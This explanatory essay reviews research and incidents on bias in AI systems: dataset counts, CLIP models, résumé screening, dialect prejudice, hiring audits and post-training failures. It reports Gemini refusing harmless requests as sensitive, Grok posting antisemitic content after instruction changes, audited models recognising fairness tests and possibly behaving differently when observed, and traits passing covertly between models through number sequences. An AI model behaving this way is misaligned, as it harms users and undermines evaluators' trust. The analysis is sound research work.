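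Uncertain labels make the problem worse. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) ran two widely used face-labelling tools on about 80,000 faces from a larger dataset by the same organisation. The male share was 57–61% with one tool and over 70% with the other. The first tool's labels suggested that Black women were slightly overrepresented, given the overall shares of women and of Black people, while the second's suggested that they were underrepresented. The published margin of error of about half a percentage point covers only the choice of sample, which affected the results much less than the choice of tool.

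A better count of how often each group appears might still not be enough to predict bias in image generators. *BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark of these models, found that their errors depended on what the prompt described. If the bias came only from having few images of Black people in the training data, the models should leave Black people out regardless of the prompt. The result therefore suggests that they also learn stereotypes about the groups that do appear. *BiasIG* also found less bias in recent models, so Girrbach and colleagues' figures for early versions of Stable Diffusion may not apply to current ones.

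### Which captions to count

A forecast also depends on choosing the right captions. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, examined why Stable Diffusion seemed to exaggerate the gender imbalances in its training data. They compared pictures of people in 62 occupations with 500 training images for each occupation. They measured *amplification* as

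$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

where *G* is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and *T* the percentage in the training pictures. For "engineer", 25% of the training pictures showed women but only 10% of the generated ones did, an amplification of 15 points.

The difference arises because people tend to mention gender in captions when it is unexpected. For example, 68% of the captions for female mechanics stated the person's gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. A prompt such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" doesn't mention gender, so the fair comparison is with captions that don't either. Among those, 10% of the engineers were women, the same share as in the generated pictures.

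Averaged over occupations and four prompts, the amplification shrank as the captions and prompts became more alike.

| Comparison | Apparent amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

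The last figure understates amplification, because many captions state the gender and the model follows them 98% of the time. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points. The averages also exclude occupations that skewed toward one gender in the training data and toward the other in the generated pictures.

Girrbach and colleagues counted every caption containing a word, including those that state the person's gender. Counting only captions that resemble real prompts might predict the model's bias better, but a developer would have to know what users will type. Seshadri and colleagues found that the same model, trained on the same data, produced mostly men for "A portrait photo of an attorney" and mostly women for "A photo of an attorney at work".

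Settings that developers choose after training also affect bias. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, studied generators that, like Stable Diffusion, start with random noise and remove it step by step. The researchers could make bias stronger or weaker without retraining the models by changing settings for this process, such as how closely the model follows the prompt and how much fresh noise it adds.

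### Changing the data

Predicting bias well across words doesn't prove that the counted pictures caused it. Most pictures of mechanics on the web show men, so almost any large web dataset would show the same imbalance. Girrbach and colleagues found that counts from LAION-400M predicted Stable Diffusion's bias about as well as CLIP's, even though Stable Diffusion learned from parts of LAION-5B, a later and larger collection. Counts from one public dataset may therefore help auditors forecast the behaviour of models trained on similar data. But for the same reason, the correlation can't identify which pictures were responsible, and Girrbach and colleagues did not retrain any models to find out.

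In *CLIP the Bias* (2024), Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained more than 150 CLIP-type models on a web dataset other than LAION-400M. They used the dataset either as it was or after dropping about 10% of the examples to balance it. In the balanced version, men and women were equally common and no occupation was linked to either.

They tested one pair of larger models by showing each model a random picture of a man and one of a woman and asking which person had a given occupation. The table shows the largest gap, across occupations, between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman.

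| Test pictures | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

On FairFace, the model trained on the original data chose the favoured gender about 69% of the time, and the balanced model about 65%. Balancing reduced the gaps by 12% to 28%, so the link between gender and occupation in the data contributed to the bias. But most of the bias remained after the researchers removed all of that link they could detect with their labels.

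One likely reason is that models learn indirect associations. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give the example of a model that connects pilots with men because cockpits look like machines, and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. For the models in the table, they also tried to balance such *proxies*, including "computer" and "briefcase". In their smaller models, however, balancing proxies as well left a stronger link between gender and occupation than balancing occupations alone, probably because the algorithm couldn't meet so many requirements at once. They call data balancing "impactful but insufficient".

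*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) compared 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets, measuring how strongly each model linked different groups with pleasant or unpleasant things. The dataset predicted the strength of these links, while the model's size and design had no significant effect. Datasets filtered for quality tended to produce stronger links, especially when a neural network did the filtering.

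The analysis pooled tests about race, gender and age with tests of whether models associate flowers more positively than insects, and musical instruments more positively than weapons. A higher score may therefore partly mean that a model has learned ordinary associations better. The comparison also only ranks datasets whose models others have already tested, and doesn't identify a feature of the data that a developer could count.

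### How filtering for DALL·E 2 removed women

OpenAI had already seen a filter change how a model depicted women. Its 2022 post *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes using classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from DALL·E 2's training data. To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier image generator, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data.

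The filtered model produced less explicit material, as intended, but also fewer images of women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model already produced more men than women, and the filtered one produced almost only men.

OpenAI then counted words in the captions before and after filtering, which took a few minutes. The filters had made "woman" 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. The company suggested that the original data might show women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might be biased. It had set the filters to catch nearly everything harmful, even if that meant many false alarms. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

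The caption count showed the direction of the problem but would have been a poor guide to its size. The ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by only about 9% (from 0.94 to 0.86), yet women almost disappeared from pictures of chief executives.

To correct the imbalance, OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. It then gave each remaining image the weight

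$$w = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid \text{image})}{P(\text{filtered} \mid \text{image})}$$

If the classifier gave an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the weight was 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4, and the image counted four times as much in training. Images similar to those the filters had removed therefore had more influence. With these weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within about 1% of their original values. After further training with the weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples OpenAI had found. The weights only corrected for the effects of filtering, so the model still tended to show chief executives as men, as the unfiltered model had.

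For the next version, DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters and added narrower ones for graphic sexual and hateful images, partly to avoid losing pictures of women. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the people in the new model's default pictures were disproportionately White, young and female. The company responded by having ChatGPT add more varied descriptions of people to users' prompts.

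OpenAI had made a similar change to DALL·E 2 without altering the training data. The company reports in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* that users were then 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. An adjustment with the same aim later caused problems for Google's Gemini.

### From CLIP to systems built on it

Few people use a CLIP model directly. Developers usually connect one to a language model to make an assistant that can describe pictures or answer questions about them.

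In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) tested whether CLIP's bias carries over to systems that connect it to a language model. They took ten CLIP models of similar accuracy but different levels of bias, connected each to the same language model, Phi-3, and trained only the small network between the two. They then compared bias in the CLIP models with bias in the finished systems. In the CLIP models, they measured whether some groups' pictures were harder to match with the right caption, and whether some groups dominated the results for descriptions that didn't mention them. In the finished systems, they measured whether the quality of answers and captions differed between groups, and whether the wording depended on the group pictured.

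Combining the measures and groups gave 28 correlations, most of them weak. The strongest, 0.61 between ethnic bias in the CLIP models and skin-tone bias in the finished systems, was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). With only ten models, the study could easily have missed a moderate link. But a developer choosing between these ten models would have learned little from their original bias scores.

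One explanation is that a CLIP model's bias varies with the kind of picture. Ramos and colleagues sorted a set of test photographs into groups by content, including sports, music and people walking. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias on the whole set had the highest gender bias on pictures with guitars. Across 29 CLIP models, gender bias on the whole set correlated at 0.59 with bias on watermarked photographs, but at −0.01 with bias on sports pictures and −0.12 with bias on guitar pictures. Some of this variation may be noise, since the groups could be as small as 100 images. Still, a bias score from one collection of photographs may be a poor predictor of bias in an application that handles another.

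Their other explanation is that connecting different CLIP models to the same language model makes them more alike. Ramos and colleagues measured how similarly the models represented a set of pictures, and found that the average similarity between models rose from 0.940 to 0.994 after training. The differences between pairs shrank to less than a fifth of their earlier size. If the finished systems are nearly the same, the small differences in their bias may be mostly due to chance.

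Ramos and colleagues go too far in concluding that this makes the original bias "largely irrelevant" to the finished system. A correlation across models can detect only biases that differ between them, and all ten CLIP models were trained on subsets of LAION-5B. If they had all learned that mechanics are men and passed this on equally, the correlations would still be close to zero. The study therefore casts doubt on using bias scores to choose between similar CLIP models, but it doesn't show whether stereotypes common to the whole dataset reach users of the finished systems.

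## Discrimination that remains when identifying words are absent

Even after an employer deletes every name, pronoun and group label from a set of résumés, a model may still be able to tell men from women using the remaining text. A screen for identity terms would find nothing in these résumés, but a model trained on them could still treat men and women differently.

### Amazon's résumé-ranking tool

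In 2014, a team at Amazon began building programs that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) draws on accounts from five people familiar with the project. The team built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms from résumés submitted over ten years, most of them by men.

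By 2015, Amazon had realised that the scores its models gave candidates for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models gave lower scores to résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to these terms, but the models could still discriminate in other ways. They also gave higher scores to résumés with verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés but would not be on a list of sensitive terms.

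Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the models often recommended unqualified people and gave results that were close to random. There is little evidence that the tool caused harm in use. Amazon said that its recruiters never used it "to evaluate candidates", though it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

### How a proxy works

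A *proxy* is a feature related to a protected characteristic, such as gender, closely enough for a model to use it instead. Suppose an employer received 1,000 applications from equally qualified people, half of them men, and hired 20% of the men and 10% of the women. The word "executed" appeared on 40% of the men's résumés and 10% of the women's, but did not affect anyone's chances of being hired.

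| | Résumés with "executed" | Hired | Résumés without it | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 40 | 300 | 60 |
| Women | 50 | 5 | 450 | 45 |
| Total | 250 | 45 (18%) | 750 | 105 (14%) |

A model trained on these decisions without gender information would learn that people who write "executed" are more likely to be hired. It would then raise the scores of 40% of the men but only 10% of the women. One such word has a small effect, but a résumé contains hundreds of words, and a model can combine many weak clues.

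### Biographies without names or pronouns

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, measured how much bias remains after identifying words are removed. They collected 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl by searching for lines that began with a name, "is a" and an occupation. The biographies covered 28 occupations, of which professor was the most common (118,400 biographies) and rapper the least (1,406). The researchers removed the first sentence of each biography, which stated the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the remaining text.

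The researchers used three types of classifier. One recorded only which words a biography contained, another averaged numerical representations of its words, and the third was a neural network that processed the words in order. They trained each type on the full text, then again on text without first names, the titles "Mr", "Mrs" and "Ms", and pronouns such as "she" and "his".

For each occupation *y*, they compared the *true positive rates* for women and men, meaning the share of each whose occupation the classifier predicted correctly:

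$$\text{Gap}_y = P(\text{predicted } y \mid \text{woman in } y) - P(\text{predicted } y \mid \text{man in } y)$$

With names and pronouns included, the first classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female surgeons, a gap of 16.5 percentage points. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those the classifier recognised. A recruiter who used it to find surgeons would therefore see a smaller share of women than the profession has.

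The same pattern held across occupations. The smaller the share of women in an occupation, the worse the classifiers did at recognising the women in it. The table shows the correlation between the gap and the share of women.

| Classifier | Full text | Names, titles and pronouns deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Words present | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged word representations | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

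Deleting the identifying words narrowed the gaps and left overall accuracy about the same. The correlations understate this improvement because they measure how closely the gaps follow the share of women, not how large they are. But some occupations still had very large gaps.

The remaining text still revealed gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained two more classifiers to predict gender from the edited biographies, using equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations. The classifiers were right 65.5% and 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The most useful words included "women", "husband" and "mother". The neural network that predicted occupations gave these words more weight when it was trained without names and pronouns, which suggests that it was using them as proxies for gender.

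A list that included those three words would probably have done better, and a developer could easily add them. But De-Arteaga and colleagues found so many words correlated with gender that deleting them all was not feasible. Some of these correlations may also arise because men and women have different specialities within an occupation, and deleting the words that describe those specialities would remove information about the job.

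Deleting a word from the training biographies also did not stop the network from responding to it. The network started with word representations learned from other web text. When the researchers tested it on biographies that included "she", it gave the word more attention weight than the network trained with pronouns did. The pretrained toxicity classifier that Steed and colleagues tested was similarly hard to correct by deletion.

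### Dialect and decisions about people

Grammar and spelling can also reveal a person's likely background. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models judge people differently when they express the same thing in African American English and in standard American English. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English and their standard American English translations. One tweet about bad dreams ends with "they be feelin too real", which becomes "they feel too real" in translation.

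The researchers put each text into prompts that did not mention race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and compared the probabilities that a model assigned to words such as "intelligent" and "lazy". They tested 12 versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The models associated speakers of African American English less strongly with jobs in general, and this was especially true of jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist. The occupations they linked most strongly to the dialect included cook, soldier and guard. The strength of an occupation's link to the dialect explained about 19% of the variation in prestige.

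Hofmann and colleagues also described hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said.

| Decision | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Convict of an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Death sentence instead of life, for murder | 27.7% | 22.8% |

These percentages also include tests on unrelated tweets in the two dialects, where differences in topic could have affected the decisions. The researchers report that translated and unrelated tweets gave consistent results overall. They also tested Appalachian English and text with errors added, and concluded that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not explain the stereotypes.

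Tests that named African Americans would have missed the models' bias against African American English. When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 most strongly associated them with positive adjectives, but both models associated the dialect with negative ones. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, an earlier model trained without human feedback, by rating the models' adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average for African Americans was 0.22 in GPT-3 and 1.05 in GPT-3.5. The average for the dialect was −1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5, a difference that could be due to chance.

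Hofmann and colleagues suggest that data filters and human feedback remove open racism but do not reduce prejudice against African American English. They did not retrain a model to test this. Online parodies of Black speech may be one source of the prejudice, and they could have more influence because genuine examples of the dialect are rare in web corpora such as C4.

More recent models also show dialect bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. The models rated the African American English versions as less intelligent, less polite and less articulate. The differences grew when the models saw both versions together, as they might when ranking job candidates. Unlike Hofmann and colleagues, Kondapally and colleagues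 found more bias when the prompt named the dialect. Training Llama to give both versions the same scores reduced the bias on some traits, but less reliably in side-by-side comparisons.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that all six models tested preferred to continue text in standard English, even after a passage in African American English. Grammar was the strongest trigger, so searching for dialect words would be a poor way to find the cause. This preference is not a judgement about the speaker, and none of these studies measured decisions by a real employer or court.

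### Hiring audits that change only the name

Newer models do better when applicants differ only in name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave 14 models pairs of otherwise identical applications for real American job adverts, one with a typically White name and one with a typically Black name. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview.

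Only pairs with different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5, released in 2023, chose only the White applicant in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{953 - 443}{24{,}024} \approx 2.12 \text{ percentage points}$$

GPT-3.5 favoured White names by more than the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) found when they sent fictitious applications to large American companies. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while most later models favoured women.

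Gao and colleagues think changes in post-training explain the reversal. They did not test this, and one model is little evidence about a whole generation. Still, a forecast based on GPT-3.5 would have been wrong about the later models.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions about them and ranked them, and the study compared the results across names associated with different races and genders. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Being listed first moved an applicant up 0.11 places on average, an effect at least as large as any demographic difference in the rankings.

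The models may have behaved well partly because they recognised the test. When asked the purpose of ranking applications that differed only in name, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on applications of varying quality, where the models offered this explanation only 2% of the time. The hiring results rule out a ranking penalty as large as one reported in earlier research on charitable aid, but the lending and triage results do not. The researchers also warn that their findings may not apply to race conveyed by dialect.

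### Wording, languages and hobbies

When companies test their own models, they often look for more explicit problems. In *Teaching Parrots to See Red*, Shieh and Monroe-White (2025) reviewed ten published self-audits by OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Of the 23 evaluations of bias and discrimination, 17 assumed hostile users, tried to provoke biased answers or started from explicit harms such as hate speech. Shieh and Monroe-White criticise them for neglecting subtler cues, including names, pronouns and dialect.

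In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) separated names and pronouns from other wording. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills. Male versions had descriptions such as "technical lead", and female versions had ones such as "people manager". Five models, most of them older, estimated salaries 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions.

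To find the cause, the researchers varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns on 300 résumés. Male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role, while male names, titles and pronouns clearly raised it in only four. Removing the names would therefore leave much of the gap. But a "technical lead" and a "people manager" may do different jobs, so some of the remaining gap could be a reasonable response to the wording.

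*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that the wording of a job advert can also trigger biased decisions, even when the candidates stay the same. Checking only the résumés would not reveal this effect.

A résumé without a name can still contain clues to the applicant's ethnicity and gender. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to 100 anonymous résumés for jobs in Singapore. "Mosque volunteering" suggested a Malay applicant, and "Building custom PCs" suggested a man. The models they tested identified ethnicity and gender with F1 scores above 0.9. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. When languages and the other clues were removed, one model's F1 score for ethnicity fell from 0.972 to 0.130.

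Across 18 models, résumés with clues suggesting the applicant was a Chinese or White man tended to do best. Asking the models to explain their decisions sometimes increased the disparities. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotyped clues, so real résumés may reveal less about an applicant's identity.

A model that can identify an applicant's background won't necessarily discriminate. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave all applicants the same language and varied only a section on their activities and interests. Nine models identified the intended background 76% of the time, and 100% of the time when the clues were obvious. Yet the average effect on suitability scores was less than 0.13 points out of 100.

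Chen and Xiao also show how a test can create the appearance of bias. When the models had to choose between two résumés, they appeared to select applicants from minority backgrounds at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo applicants. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time, and the disparity disappeared. Forced choices can't fully explain Tan and colleagues' results, because they allowed ties. Differences between the studies in clues, models and countries may also matter.

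Applicants may not choose the clues that reveal their gender. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that gender could still be predicted from German résumés written by ChatGPT, Gemini and Qwen after anonymisation and the removal of gendered language.

The evidence from real hiring so far consists more of allegations than measurements. Gao and colleagues describe a June 2026 ruling that Workday, a maker of screening software, must face claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling does not establish that the software discriminated.

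### Traits passed on through numbers

A person could in principle recognise proxies in training data, but a model can also acquire another model's trait from data with no visible connection to that trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called *subliminal learning*, in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works and when it fails.

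Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal, such as cats. They ask it to continue sequences of random numbers and discard any answer that contains anything but numbers. They then train a second model, the student, on the remaining answers. The student names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. A blocklist or toxicity classifier would not flag the numbers.

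The effect generally requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) notes that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. More data can strengthen the effect. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students' internal representations of images shifted towards the teacher's trait by 0.81% after training on 10,000 number sequences and by 5.44% after 100,000.

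The training method matters as well. Nief and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights *W*₀ unchanged and adds a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here *B* and *A* are narrow tables of numbers, α sets the size of the correction, and the *rank*, *r*, limits how complex it can be. When the animal was the wolf, a Qwen student named it in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512, compared with 9% before training. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights.

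The effect also depended on the instructions that accompanied the questions. The student named wolves in 50% of answers when training and testing used the same standard instructions, but in only 13% when the test omitted them. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1. They call the phenomenon fragile, but they studied small open models and could not examine the training method used for the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues observed the effect.

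These experiments show the limits of content filters but do not document discrimination by a system in use. The traits tested are mostly harmless preferences, and none of the studies shows a hiring system acquiring a prejudice this way. The finding matters most to developers who train a model on text generated by another version of the same model, because checking that text for offensive words would not rule out the transfer of a trait.

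### What explicit terms are still useful for

Screening for explicit terms can still be useful. Searching for "women's" takes little effort, and Amazon's models did penalise the word. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' experiment, deleting names and pronouns reduced the gaps with almost no loss of accuracy. Developers can also test a finished model by swapping gendered words, which in the same experiment changed between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predicted occupations, depending on the classifier.

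Auditors can't find the remaining bias without knowing which group people belong to. For example, *PopResume* (2026) uses group labels to separate score differences that come from education and work experience from those that come from proxies such as names and addresses.

Those labels may come from the words a developer wants to remove. De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred gender from the pronouns in the biographies, then hid the pronouns from the classifiers. If they had deleted the pronouns without recording gender first, they could not have calculated the remaining gender gaps.

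## Harms that arise after training

Developers keep changing a system after its main training. They tune it for a particular use, connect it to search engines, and write a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives along with each user's request. Google blamed changes made at this stage for a well-known failure in 2024, and xAI did the same in 2025. Both companies were explaining their own mistakes, and outsiders have been able to check only part of their accounts.

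### Gemini's historical pictures

In February 2024, Google let users of its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people, then paused the feature about three weeks later. According to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024), pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings outraged many people, as did Gemini's apparent refusal to depict white people.

Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players, for example, wouldn't produce players of only one ethnicity. But the tuning didn't account for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those about particular historical settings. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests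 as sensitive.

Value the Markets' *Google says its AI image-generator would sometimes 'overcompensate' for diversity* calls Raghavan's account a "partial explanation". He doesn't say whether Google trained the model further, rewrote users' prompts or did both.

An independent experiment suggests that Google's account is plausible. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion for pictures of people in historical events, with and without an added request for diversity, which they worded in two ways. They couldn't test Gemini because Google had switched the feature off. A program labelled the faces by race, and the researchers calculated the share of seven racial groups that each picture correctly included or left out. With the added request, this share fell from 64.9% to about 56.5% for DALL·E 3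 under both wordings, and from 63.7% to 60.8% or 58.6% for Stable Diffusion, depending on the wording.

Adding a single phrase that asks for diversity can make historical pictures less accurate with no change to the training data. DALL·E 3's pictures were often wrong even without that request, showing an average of 1.3 more racial groups per picture than the historical record supported. Labelling errors, or OpenAI's practice of adding varied descriptions of people to prompts, may explain some of this excess. When Wan and colleagues kept the diversity request but also gave DALL·E 3 relevant facts from Wikipedia, accuracy rose to about 69%, higher than without the request.

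Google could have learned from a scan of its training captions that pictures of some occupations showed mostly one group, which would have been a reason to tune for variety. But the same scan would have led Google to expect, wrongly, that Gemini would draw Vikings as white, since most pictures of Vikings presumably show white people. If Google also trained the model on extra examples, screening those would probably have flagged nothing, because they would have been ordinary pictures of varied people. Tests of the finished product would have revealed the problem if someone had thought to include historical requests.

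### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Users of the social network X can tag it in a public conversation, and it replies in the same thread. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that on 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler, repeated an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI apologised later that week and blamed a software update, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The Dutch web page *Groks instructies* reproduces the company's full statement. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, the update added a set of old instructions to those Grok received. xAI then removed instructions one by one to see which mattered, and identified three. One described Grok as unafraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another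 told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

xAI said these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce hateful views that users had already expressed in a thread. The company switched Grok off on X about 16 hours after the update and deleted the added instructions. It said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

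None of the three lines contains a slur or names a social group, so a blocklist or a search for identity terms would not have flagged them. A scan of the training data could not have predicted the change either, because if xAI is right that the model stayed the same, any count of flagged text in its training data was the same before and after the update.

The training data may still have contributed. An expert quoted by Czopek points out that xAI trained Grok partly on posts from X, and the surname meme must have come from those posts, other training data or the threads Grok was answering. An auditor who screened the posts could have found that Grok was trained on such material. But the web text used to train other chatbots presumably contains it too, and most of them don't praise Hitler in public. Separating the effect of the X posts from that of Grok's instructions would require giving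 the same instructions to models trained with and without the posts.

Others explained the failure differently. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Talia Ringer, a computer scientist quoted in Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, suspected that xAI had quietly released an early version of its next model. Ringer thought a real fix would probably require retraining.

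xAI had also made another change that its statement didn't blame. Shortly before the failure, it had told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could support. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported complaints about Grok's politics on the morning of 8 July, and quoted a programmer who attributed the shift to the new system prompt. xAI withdrew this permission after the antisemitic posts but restored it on 15 July, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. The company evidently didn't consider it the main cause, but nobody outside xAI has confirmed that.

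The New York Times tested whether instructions alone could change Grok's opinions by asking it 41 political questions under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. By 11 July, the changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right and about a third to the left, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave more neutral answers. These results support the general claim that a system prompt can change Grok's behaviour, but the Times asked only about politics and didn't test xAI's explanation of the antisemitic posts.

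The effects of an instruction may be hard to forecast, because even the position of a piece of information can matter. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) told six commercial models which group a reader belonged to, for example that the reader was Christian, and asked for a description of another group. The descriptions were more biased in sentiment when this information was in the system prompt than in the user's message, and the difference was greater in larger models. A company that builds a product on another firm's model can add its own system prompt but often can't see the one already there, so it may be unable to check the complete instructions.

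Chatbots can also take in new text while people are using them. xAI's next model, Grok 4, searched for Musk's opinions before answering some sensitive questions, until the company intervened (The Decoder, *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, 2025). A post by Musk could therefore affect an answer the same day, long after any scan of the training data.

### Screening users' requests

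If harm can arise after training, a developer might do better to screen users' prompts than training data. In *Bias Ahead*, Voria, De Lucia and colleagues (2026) propose flagging "sensitive prompts", which are requests that aren't biased themselves but are likely to produce biased or harmful answers because of their subject. They present such flags as an early warning of unfair treatment.

Their dataset, SENSY, contains 12,801 requests. The researchers had ChatGPT write 3,436 of them and took the other 9,365 from real conversations on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Two annotators labelled 2,710 requests sensitive and 10,091 non-sensitive.

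Voria and colleagues then selected 500 requests and gave each one to three small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three times per model. They judged all 4,500 answers by hand. They counted an answer as inadequate if it was misleading or imprecise, had an inappropriate tone, or failed to acknowledge that the request was sensitive. The table shows the share of adequate answers, calculated from the published counts.

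| Subject of the request | Llama 3.1 | DeepSeek | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion and philosophy | 82% | 79% | 89% |
| Politics and society | 79% | 66% | 63% |
| Identity and diversity | 74% | 77% | 81% |
| Sexual | 71% | unclear | 67% |
| Security | 64% | 60% | 65% |
| Health and well-being | 58% | 57% | 61% |
| Relationships and feelings | 59% | 50% | 44% |
| All subjects | 69.5% | about 65% | 67.3% |

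DeepSeek's total is approximate because its published counts for sexual requests add up to 76, although the sample had only 63.

Roughly a third of the answers were inadequate, and Voria and colleagues conclude that sensitive requests carry a higher risk. But all 500 requests belonged to the seven sensitive subjects, so the study has no rate for non-sensitive requests to compare this with. Small models also make mistakes about arithmetic and geography. If a third of their answers to non-sensitive requests were inadequate too, knowing that a request was sensitive would not help predict a bad answer.

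Adding non-sensitive requests wouldn't be enough to fix the test, because only answers to sensitive requests can fail just for not acknowledging that the request is sensitive. Suppose a model makes factual errors in 10% of its answers on every subject, and another 20% of its answers to sensitive requests are accurate but don't acknowledge the sensitivity. It would fail on 30% of sensitive requests and 10% of the rest, and the whole difference would come from the definition of failure.

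Voria and colleagues criticised the models for not advising people with health problems to see a professional, but the researchers' own instructions may have made this omission more common. They had told the models to be concise, avoid commentary about their answers and use no more than 160 words. A model following those instructions might leave out such advice.

Many of the failures also had little to do with bias. When someone asked how to have an affair and hide it from his wife, the models offered suggestions without mentioning the deception. That may be a bad answer, but it doesn't treat one social group worse than another. Voria and colleagues list identity and diversity among the three most problematic subjects, yet by their counts its adequacy rate ranks first or second for two of the models and third for the other. They did find some stereotyping there, with all three models completing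 "Man is to doctor as woman is to..." with "nurse".

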